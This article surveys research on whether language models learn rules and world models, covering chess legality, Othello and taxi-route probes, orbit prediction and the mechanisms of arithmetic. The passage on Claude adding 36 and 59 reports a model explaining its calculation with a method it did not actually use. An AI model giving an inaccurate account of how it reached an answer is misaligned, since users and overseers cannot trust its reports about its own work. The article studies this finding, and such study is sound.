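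Real errors are not independent of one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models play each other, with 40 games per pairing. The models received the position and the move history but no list of legal moves. They had three retries per move and no explanation of what was wrong. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always averaged more than five and often more than ten. These counts include badly formatted moves as well as illegal ones.

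In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because models have memorised standard openings and later positions are more complex. One frequent error was leaving the king in check. A player in check must deal with the threat immediately, so a piece on the far side of the board can make an otherwise legal move illegal.

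An average legality rate therefore overstates the risk in the opening and understates it in the endgame. The number of retries also varied with the strength of the opponent, which suggests that errors cluster in certain games. At Fable 5.2's rate, a model would make 72 illegal attempts in 100 games of 40 moves. About 48 of those games would have none if the errors were independent, but 88 would have none if the errors came six to a game. This makes the calculated percentages in the table a rough guide to the scale of the problem rather than a forecast.

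### Format, legal moves and the position

An illegal or unusable move can come from several failures. The model may have lost track of the position. It may have the right position but fail to work out which moves are legal. Or it may choose a legal move but write it in a form the program cannot read. Researchers can tell these failures apart by changing the model's input.

Models often have trouble with the format of a chess task. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play Black against an opponent that moved at random. A model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move, and it lost if it used up its attempts without a valid action. Models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games this way, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. Ignorance of the rules probably does not explain most of these losses, since the models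 could ask for the legal moves at any time.

A model can follow the instructions and still play badly. Qwen2.5-Max never lost through an invalid action, but it drew 29 of its 30 games against the random opponent, mostly by shuffling pieces until the game reached its maximum length.

Kolasani and colleagues also removed the option to request legal moves. Grok 3 Mini's score, with a draw counted as half a win, fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, but o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. When they put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt and left only the command to make a move, o4-mini scored 96.7%. For o4-mini, handling the commands seems to have been harder than finding a legal move. But with only 30 games per setting, differences of about 10 points may be due to chance.

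Liu and colleagues counted unreadable answers and illegal moves separately. In games without a list of legal moves, 51.1% of the attempts by OpenAI's o3 were unreadable, some perhaps because they were cut off at the length limit, and only 1.6% were readable but illegal. For DeepSeek-V3, 1.4% were unreadable and 40.8% were illegal. A single score for failed moves would have made o3 look worse at following the rules than DeepSeek-V3, even though o3 broke them far less often.

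*ChessArena* reports a separate test in which each model chose a move in the same 1,000 positions under several conditions. The table gives the percentage of those moves that were legal. For the last column, the models received only the moves played so far, as in blindfold chess.

| Model | Board and list of legal moves | Board only | Moves so far only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
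| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |

When given a list of legal moves, a model only has to copy one, so the first column mainly measures whether it can follow instructions, and all six models could. The drop from the first column to the second shows how often they failed to find a legal move when given only the board, which was a substantial problem for five of the six. The drop from the second column to the third shows how much worse they did when they had to keep track of the position themselves.

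The four reasoning models did much worse without the board. Liu and colleagues read the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that these models were trying to rebuild the board from the move list, which became very difficult in long games. GPT-4.1 did no worse without the board and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, though neither was running as a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move, which looked more like guessing, while Claude seemed to reconstruct the position in few words. These two models may also have coped without the board because recorded games usually appear as lists of moves, so a list is closer to what they learned from than a description of the board.

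### Reading a board and checking a move

Even when a model receives the position, it has to work out where each piece stands. The usual notation, FEN, writes out the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. In the row "3q4", the 3 stands for three empty squares, so the queen is on the fourth square. The model has to count to find what is on a given square, much as it must to find the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

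Wen and colleagues found evidence that this step goes wrong. Their benchmark has 3,500 questions, of which 1,100 cover the basics, such as listing every legal move in a position or giving the exact board after up to 15 more moves. An answer that omits one legal move counts as wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% of these basic questions right, but some of its errors elsewhere in the benchmark came from misplacing a knight or inventing a piece. The FEN already gives the location of every piece, but when the researchers also listed which piece stood on which square, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%.

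Misreading the board cannot fully explain the illegal moves. In another test, Liu and colleagues gave models a position and a square and asked which piece stood there and what its legal moves were. DeepSeek-R1 identified every piece correctly, and 99.2% of the moves it listed were legal. But when it had to choose a move from the board alone, 17.5% of its choices were illegal. The answer format is unlikely to be the cause, because R1 scored 100% when it was given the list of legal moves.

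A player needs only one legal move, and R1 could almost always have confirmed its choice by listing the moves of the piece it wanted to move. Its illegal moves more likely occurred because it often skipped this check than because errors add up when a player has to consider all the pieces, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues suggest. (The positions in the two tests also differed, and some long answers may have run out of space.) If R1 did skip the check, it had a nearly reliable way to avoid illegal moves and still produced them, because nothing made it check its final answer.

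### Unfamiliar positions

Models usually make fewer illegal moves when they reason before each move. On the public leaderboard, 91.2% of GPT-5's moves were legal without reasoning (54 games), and 100% were legal with a medium amount of reasoning (22 games). A user who saw the 100% result might conclude that GPT-5 had learned the rules.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared models' moves in the kind of positions that occur in ordinary games with their moves in increasingly unfamiliar ones, including randomised boards. The rate of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less familiar, even though the rules are the same on any board. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of the least familiar positions, although it used about five times as many reasoning tokens there as in familiar ones.

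The paper argues that a person who knows the rules would be slower on a strange board but would not break the rules more often, since checking a move takes a limited number of steps and no judgement. It did not test this by having people play the same positions, but the result for GPT-5 does not depend on the comparison. GPT-5 made no illegal moves in 22 games but made some on boards unlike those in the games, which is the kind of distribution shift that Rathkopf warns about. It still played legally in most of the strange positions, so the result does not show that it had only memorised moves, but what it had learned was less general than the rules.

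The result also doesn't show how newer models would do, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025. High legality rates in ordinary games, such as GPT-6 Astra's 99.5%, don't settle that question either.

### Legal play without written reasoning

The best evidence that language models do more than guess at legal moves comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old model released in September 2023. On the leaderboard, 99.6% of its moves are legal, even though it doesn't write out any reasoning. That rate is higher than Claude Fable 5.2's and is based on 118 games instead of 11. The similarly named GPT-3.5 Turbo has a rate of 47.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is also about as strong as Maia-1100, an engine that imitates average human players.

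Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Nicholas Carlini and conclude that the older model relies on memorised patterns rather than reasoning. But it cannot have memorised every position in 118 games against varied opponents. Its patterns must also apply to new positions, and they produce legal moves about 249 times in 250. In ordinary games, such patterns differ little from the rules themselves. The difference would show up on boards like the randomised ones, which the leaderboard does not include.

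The contrast between the two GPT-3.5 models also shows that we can infer little about language models in general from one model's errors. How often illegal moves occur depends on the particular model, its training and the form of the question.

Training can reduce illegal moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that a model that learns only from game records has to infer legality from statistical patterns, which leaves it prone to illegal moves when a position differs from those in its training. The paper therefore examines reinforcement learning that rewards legal moves directly. Liu and colleagues used a similar reward on Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model. The model originally chose a legal move only 9.8% of the time when given a board without a list of legal moves. Training on chess discussions and on other models' worked examples raised this to 66.3%, and reinforcement learning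 with separate rewards for the right format, a legal move and a strong move raised it to 87.6%.

A program checked each move against the rules during this last stage, but about one move in eight was still illegal afterwards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may still depend on memorisation.

### Board positions inside the network

Researchers can also look for the board position inside the network. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. For instance, a probe might predict which piece, if any, is on e4 after the twentieth move. If the probe is accurate on games it was not trained on, the network's internal state contains that information.

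Kenneth Li and colleagues applied this method to a network trained on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The network had never received a picture or description of the board, but the probes could recover which squares were empty and which player's discs were on the others. Adam Karvonen found the same for a network trained on chess games. In learning to predict the next move, both networks had come to represent the state of the game, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such networks only learn which moves tend to follow which.

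A probe can read the board from a network's internal numbers even if that information has no effect on the output. To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues altered those numbers to encode a different one, and the predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the board than the probe alone provides.

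Representing the position is also different from representing which moves it allows. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses separate probes for each in OthelloGPT, a network of the kind Li and colleagues studied. One set detects what is on each square, and the other detects whether a move is legal and, if not, which rule it breaks. For the second set, the researchers cut a real game off after a certain move, then make a copy in which that last move is illegal. The two versions differ by a single token, so a probe cannot succeed by picking up on other differences between the games.

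Small error rates add up across the squares of a board, as they do across the moves of a game. A probe that reads each of the 64 squares correctly 99% of the time gets the whole board right only about 53% of the time, if the errors are independent. Some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the network, but a single misplaced piece can make a legal move look illegal or an illegal move look legal.

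Li and Karvonen studied networks that were each trained on only one kind of game. Their results show that training on move lists can produce a representation of the board, but not that a general-purpose chatbot has one, or that a network with one keeps it accurate on unfamiliar boards. Researchers can sometimes read the board from a network that still gets the moves wrong, so they also test Othello models purely on their behaviour, by comparing the moves the models allow with the moves the rules allow.

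## Street directions and planetary orbits predicted without the underlying rule

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops behavioural tests of this kind for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, including street maps and board games. It begins with a simplified game of Connect-4, in which a model with no information about the board almost always makes a legal move.

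### Legal moves without any knowledge of the board

Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only rule is that a player can't choose a full column. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs and a model picks a column at random every turn. Each column can contain 0 to 1,000 discs, so it has 1,001 possible heights. No column is full in (1,000/1,001)^7, or 99.3%, of board states, and in all of these the model is certain to make a legal move.

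A full game of 7,000 moves would expose the model's errors, because the model would avoid an illegal move only if its random choices put exactly 1,000 discs in each column. The errors come near the end of the game, when columns fill up, so a test that samples single moves from all possible states rarely finds them.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully learned the rules if it allows exactly the right next moves in every state. But a model that is right in nearly every state may still be far from learning them. This is because, under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states can be distinguished by a sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that sequence may be long. The paper shows two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves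 are legal on both. A model could confuse these boards and still pass a very large number of tests.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. They generated routes between these points and wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as N, NW, E. They then trained transformers only to predict the next direction, without giving them the map.

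Each of the three models was trained on a different set of routes: the shortest routes, the shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, or random walks through the streets. On new pairs of start and destination, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-route model's answers were the true shortest route. Probes like those used on the chess and Othello networks could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal numbers more than 90% of the time.

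Two further tests cover more than the next turn. The compression test checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. The researchers create two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The taxi's options depend only on where it is and where it is going, so any continuation that is valid after one route is valid after the other. The model generates 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair passes only if the model gives every turn in all 30 a probability above 1% after the second route.

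The distinction test checks whether a model treats different places differently. The researchers take two routes that end in different places and find continuations that are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the correct route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one route that are in fact valid after only that route.

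| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-route model almost never proposes an illegal turn on ordinary routes, yet it passes only 10% of the compression pairs and reproduces only 20% of the real differences between places. These scores make it look somewhat worse than it is. Its training routes never include legal turns that lengthen the trip, so a model that had learned them perfectly would give such turns almost no probability. The distinction test counts this as an error because it compares the model with the street map rather than the training routes.

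This explanation does not apply to the random-walk model, which still fails half of the compression pairs. But the test is strict, because a pair passes only if all 30 continuations pass. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail (0.977^30 ≈ 0.5). The same model scored 100% when the continuations were only one turn long.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed maps from the models' routes, using a program that added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for a route. The map from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes had impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that runs east, and others that would need flyovers. The maps from the two shortest-route models were incoherent too. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to valid routes at the random-walk model's error rate, and the map from those routes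 was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's problems went beyond occasional errors.

### Detours and the value of varied data

A navigation system has to cope with closed streets. To simulate this, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a valid route to the destination, and let the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid.

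| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The routes in the shortest-route training set average a little under 40 turns, so with a 1% detour rate, about a third of them would include a detour. About a third of the model's routes failed, which suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route fail. Shortest routes contain no examples of getting back on course, so a detour puts the model in a situation its training never covered. Random walks include many such situations, and the model trained on them still completed nearly every route when half its turns were replaced.

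The same contrast appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Without interference, both played entirely legal games. When the researchers replaced 1% of the championship model's moves with random legal ones, only 66% of its games stayed legal, and at 10% only 5% did. The synthetic-game model kept at least 97% of its games legal at every rate up to 50%. It also scored 0.98 for compression precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games include only part of what the rules allow.

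The taxi models differed in size and amount of training data as well as in the variety of their routes. The random-walk model had about 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-route model and 17 times as many parameters. But the simulated-traffic model, which was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, handled detours even worse than the shortest-route model. The variety of its routes is therefore the more likely reason the random-walk model handled detours better.

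### Illegal turns from a model with an accurate map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk model does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal numbers, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. In 89% of cases, they could also read off which intersection a legal turn leads to.

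The model uses this map. In one test, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and the researchers altered the internal numbers to encode a different intersection, also one turn from the destination but in another direction. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the alteration.

The model makes illegal turns mainly because it loses track of where the taxi is. The network stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can interfere. The model may then favour a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. The signal is especially weak when a ride has already lasted 60 turns and the destination is still at least 20 turns away. Such states make up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test used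 to reconstruct the maps.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression precision rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and found that the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The failures arose later, during long and unusual continuations, so a low compression score for this model is not evidence that it mistakes one intersection for two different ones.

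The finding supports the objection that models can learn rules from examples, but it also shows that a model can break a rule it has learned. The model had an accurate map and used it, but still produced illegal turns. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 could list a chess piece's legal moves almost perfectly and yet choose illegal ones.

The shortest-route model did not have a comparable map. In the same analysis, only 12.7% of its intersections reached the 90% standard, and the researchers could read off only 23.5% of its streets. (This standard is stricter than the earlier probe's, which measured accuracy over all examples together, so a few busy intersections could raise the score.)

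Changes to training can reduce these failures further. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained the network to predict the next turn and also to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the turn taken. The added task encourages the network to keep a compact summary of where it is. On the random walks, it raised compression precision from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes with 75% detours from 85% to 95%. Training a model to predict eight turns ahead also gave 95% valid routes but did not improve compression precision. All these models went through the data six times instead of once, which may be why even the ordinary one beat the original model's 0.50 and 74%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens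 ahead improves compression precision on the shortest-route data as well.

### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

The rule behind planetary motion is a formula instead of a list of streets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity:

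F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to many problems besides planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match. High accuracy is partly easy to reach because a planet often moves little between observations, but the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was still about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

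The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further to output the force on a planet. They first gave it 1% of the true forces for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the force. They applied symbolic regression to the results, using a program to search for the formula that best fit the predictions. Five samples of the model's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force F was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), so distance had no effect on it.

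As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the regression can find the law when the predictions follow it.

The results show only that the fine-tuned model's predictions did not follow a stable law. The five formulas are not evidence of laws stored in the network. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly wrong, the formula will change from sample to sample.

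### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment is one use of a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A few examples are never enough to determine a rule, so anything that learns from them has to fill in the rest. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to do this in one way rather than another. If a model has learned that a game depends on the position of the pieces, it should also use that position when it learns something new about the game.

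For Othello, the probe works as follows.

1. The researchers label each board position 0 or 1 at random.
2. They fine-tune the model on 100 move sequences with the labels of the boards they lead to.
3. They record which labels the model gives to other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, but not consistently do so when the boards differ. A transformer whose top moves were nearly always legal scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. In a similar test on orbits, a model often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different ones for planets in nearly the same state.

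In Othello, two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. The transformer told such boards apart less well than boards with different legal moves (0.46 against 0.63), and the other four types of network in the study showed the same gap. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong one that still allowed the right next moves. Training on next moves helps to explain this, since telling apart two boards that allow the same moves does little to improve the next prediction and matters only later in the game.

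Merging states in this way is not always harmful. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, and it can use the recent positions it has stored to correct itself before it makes an illegal one. Early in training, the model groups intersections by their legal turns, and it learns to tell them apart later. A model with an accurate map can therefore show the same grouping.

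The probe can also fail to detect knowledge that is useful in practice. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the Othello test, so by this measure training had not helped. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both models to identify which player had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Networks with better probe scores still tended to do better on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, so the probe is informative but imprecise.

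### Whether a transformer can learn Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to how the original experiment presented the data. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network starts with an unrelated random code for every token, so it has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The original model had only partly learned this, and its codes matched the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

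Liu and colleagues therefore used exact coordinates. Small errors then grew as the model built on its own predictions, and planets sometimes fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more robust to these errors. It then predicted orbits well, but it did so from the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, rather than from the force of gravity. Given 100 past positions, a probe could recover the ellipse's shape from the model's internal numbers almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998), and the force less precisely (about 0.9).

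The result reversed when the model received only the two latest positions. The R² was now about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The physics makes this plausible. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has everything the formula needs except the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. To predict well, the network has to work out the acceleration in some form.

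A transformer can thus learn to compute a Newtonian force, but here it had considerable help from the researchers. They built in the knowledge that a planet's future depends only on its present position and velocity. They also kept the sun's pull the same in every system, so the network did not have to learn how the force depends on mass. The model that had learned ellipses made more accurate long-range forecasts, so anyone choosing between the two by how well they predicted orbits would have picked the one with the less accurate representation of force.

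Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins but also trained the transformer to predict the planet's angular momentum, a measure of its motion around the star that stays constant along an orbit. This improved the orbit forecasts, but better estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better long-range forecasts. In a separate experiment on pendulums and springs, the researchers had a model calculate each new state with an equation of motion. They supplied the equation's general form, and the model learned the details. Every forecast went through this equation, so the model could not bypass the physics. For a damped pendulum, the typical error in the angle over 400 steps fell from 1.13 to 0.04 radians.

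### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a model that fails afterwards may have encoded the physics before fine-tuning and lost it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it with a 109-million-parameter transformer, but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe to estimate the force from its internal numbers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

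The same kind of probe reached only 0.45 when given the raw coordinates, so it could not have done this on its own. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates found a 1/r² term, as in Newton's law, plus a remainder. The estimates were still off by about 25% on average, so the network had learned only an approximation to the force.

Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. During fine-tuning, the network lost information about the planets' speed and distance from the star, while information about mass remained. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the five false laws, because Vafa and colleagues say they derived those formulas after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

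Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks predicted the next state well, and linear probes found almost no usable information about the gas's internal energy. Yet full fine-tuning produced estimates of that energy that had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the network the task from scratch.

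Probing an unchanged network is a better way than fine-tuning to find out whether it has learned anything about force from predicting positions. But someone who plans to adapt an orbit model to a new task needs to know whether it will keep what it learned, and the fine-tuning results suggest it may not.

### From small models to frontier systems

The taxi and orbit models are small by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of data. A frontier language model has been trained on many descriptions of Newton's law, can reason before it answers and can write a program to apply the law. The small models' error rates are therefore a poor guide to a chatbot's. The Connect-4 argument still applies to models of any size, because it is about what a high rate of legal next steps can prove.

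Both studies led by Vafa included tests of general-purpose language models. In the 2024 paper, eight models attempted puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible arrangement. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. GPT-4 often accepted a statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression precision was 0.21. The highest score among the eight was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

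For the 2025 paper, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The models almost certainly knew the law, but they had to recognise that it applied and then calculate hundreds of values, and the experiment does not show which step failed.

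Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a test closer to what scientists would want from a language model. The model studies how objects move in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, then explains the law behind the motion and writes it as a program. In one sample answer, a model proposed that gravity in a two-dimensional world weakens with distance as 1/r instead of 1/r². One answer doesn't show how often models succeed, but a law written as a program is much easier to check than one hidden in a network's weights, because anyone can test the program against new observations.

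## Arithmetic by models that can state the procedure

The networks trained on taxi routes and orbits could not put their rules into words, so researchers had to infer what they had learned. Any current chatbot can explain long multiplication correctly: multiply digit by digit, carry, shift each row and add up the rows. But it may not calculate the way it says it does. Researchers who looked inside models during addition found other methods, and models that can describe the schoolbook method still get some long sums wrong.

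Stating a rule, having a procedure for applying it and carrying out that procedure without mistakes are separate abilities. People who have one tend to have the others, because most people who can explain long multiplication learned it by doing it. A language model learns to explain arithmetic from text that explains it and learns to calculate from text that contains sums, and nothing in pretraining forces its calculations to be consistent with its explanations.

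### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They broke the network's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable property such as a number ending in 9. They then followed which features strengthened which others and found two paths running in parallel.

1. One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92.
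2. The other path found the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed a "lookup table" feature for adding two such numbers, which fed a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Combining the paths this way works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method also gives 95, but it is not the one the researchers had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately because it improved the model's predictions. The answer is right, but the explanation is a hallucination, so a user can't learn from it how the model reached 95.

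The same lookup feature was also active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude therefore has a general procedure for last digits, rather than just a memorised answer to this sum, and uses it even where there is no plus sign. This supports the objection that models learn rules, although the rule Claude learned was not the one it described.

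### Heuristics or an algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models do arithmetic, focusing on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. About 200 neurons in each of that model's later layers (1.5%) were enough to account for most of its arithmetic. Of these neurons, 91% responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the probability of the right answer, 158, and together they usually make it the most likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorised answers.

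To test the account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because other heuristics also favoured the right answer. In Pythia, another model, they switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, and accuracy fell close to zero.

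When the model got a problem wrong, Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristic neurons applied than when it got one right, but those neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. They had expected the model to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered. A user would find it hard to guess from a problem alone whether the model will get it wrong.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) describes something closer to an algorithm in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers along a helix, like a coiled spring, and add two numbers by combining their positions. The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm because positions around a turn repeat as hours do on a clock, where seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. If one turn covers ten numbers, a number's position around the turn gives its last digit, and its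 position along the helix's length gives its size.

The two accounts overlap, since Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such repeating patterns but consider them only part of the mechanism. Their own result may also depend on how Llama 3 receives numbers. Each number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the input doesn't contain the separate digits that the schoolbook method works on. A model that receives digits separately might calculate differently.

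### What one multiplication requires

Multiplication needs many more intermediate results than addition. To multiply 4,827 by 3,694 by hand, a person can work out one column of the answer at a time, starting from the right. Let a₀ be the last digit of the first number, a₁ the digit before it and so on, and likewise b₀ and b₁ for the second number. For column k,

total_k = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

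The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column.

| Column | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×4 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Tens | 7×9 + 2×4 | 71 | 2 | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 2×9 + 8×4 | 92 | 7 | 99 | 9 | 9 |
| Thousands | 7×3 + 2×6 + 8×9 + 4×4 | 121 | 9 | 130 | 0 | 13 |
| Ten thousands | 2×3 + 8×6 + 4×9 | 90 | 13 | 103 | 3 | 10 |
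| Hundred thousands | 8×3 + 4×6 | 48 | 10 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Millions | 4×3 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the first digit, so the answer is 17,830,938. Reaching it took 16 products, seven totals and seven carries, almost none of which appear in the answer. A model that writes out its steps can use these 30 numbers as input for later steps. If it answers at once, it has only the question and the earlier digits of the answer to work from, and it has to produce each token in a single pass through its layers. It also usually writes the leftmost digit first, although the carries start from the right.

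The outer digits are the easiest. Rounding to 4,800 × 3,700 gives about 17.8 million, and 7 × 4 gives the final 8. The middle digits are much harder. The 0 in the thousands column depends on ten of the 16 products. If the carry into that column were 8 instead of 9, the answer would be 17,829,938. That is wrong by about 0.006%, and it would pass the two quick checks people tend to use, the rough size and the last digit.

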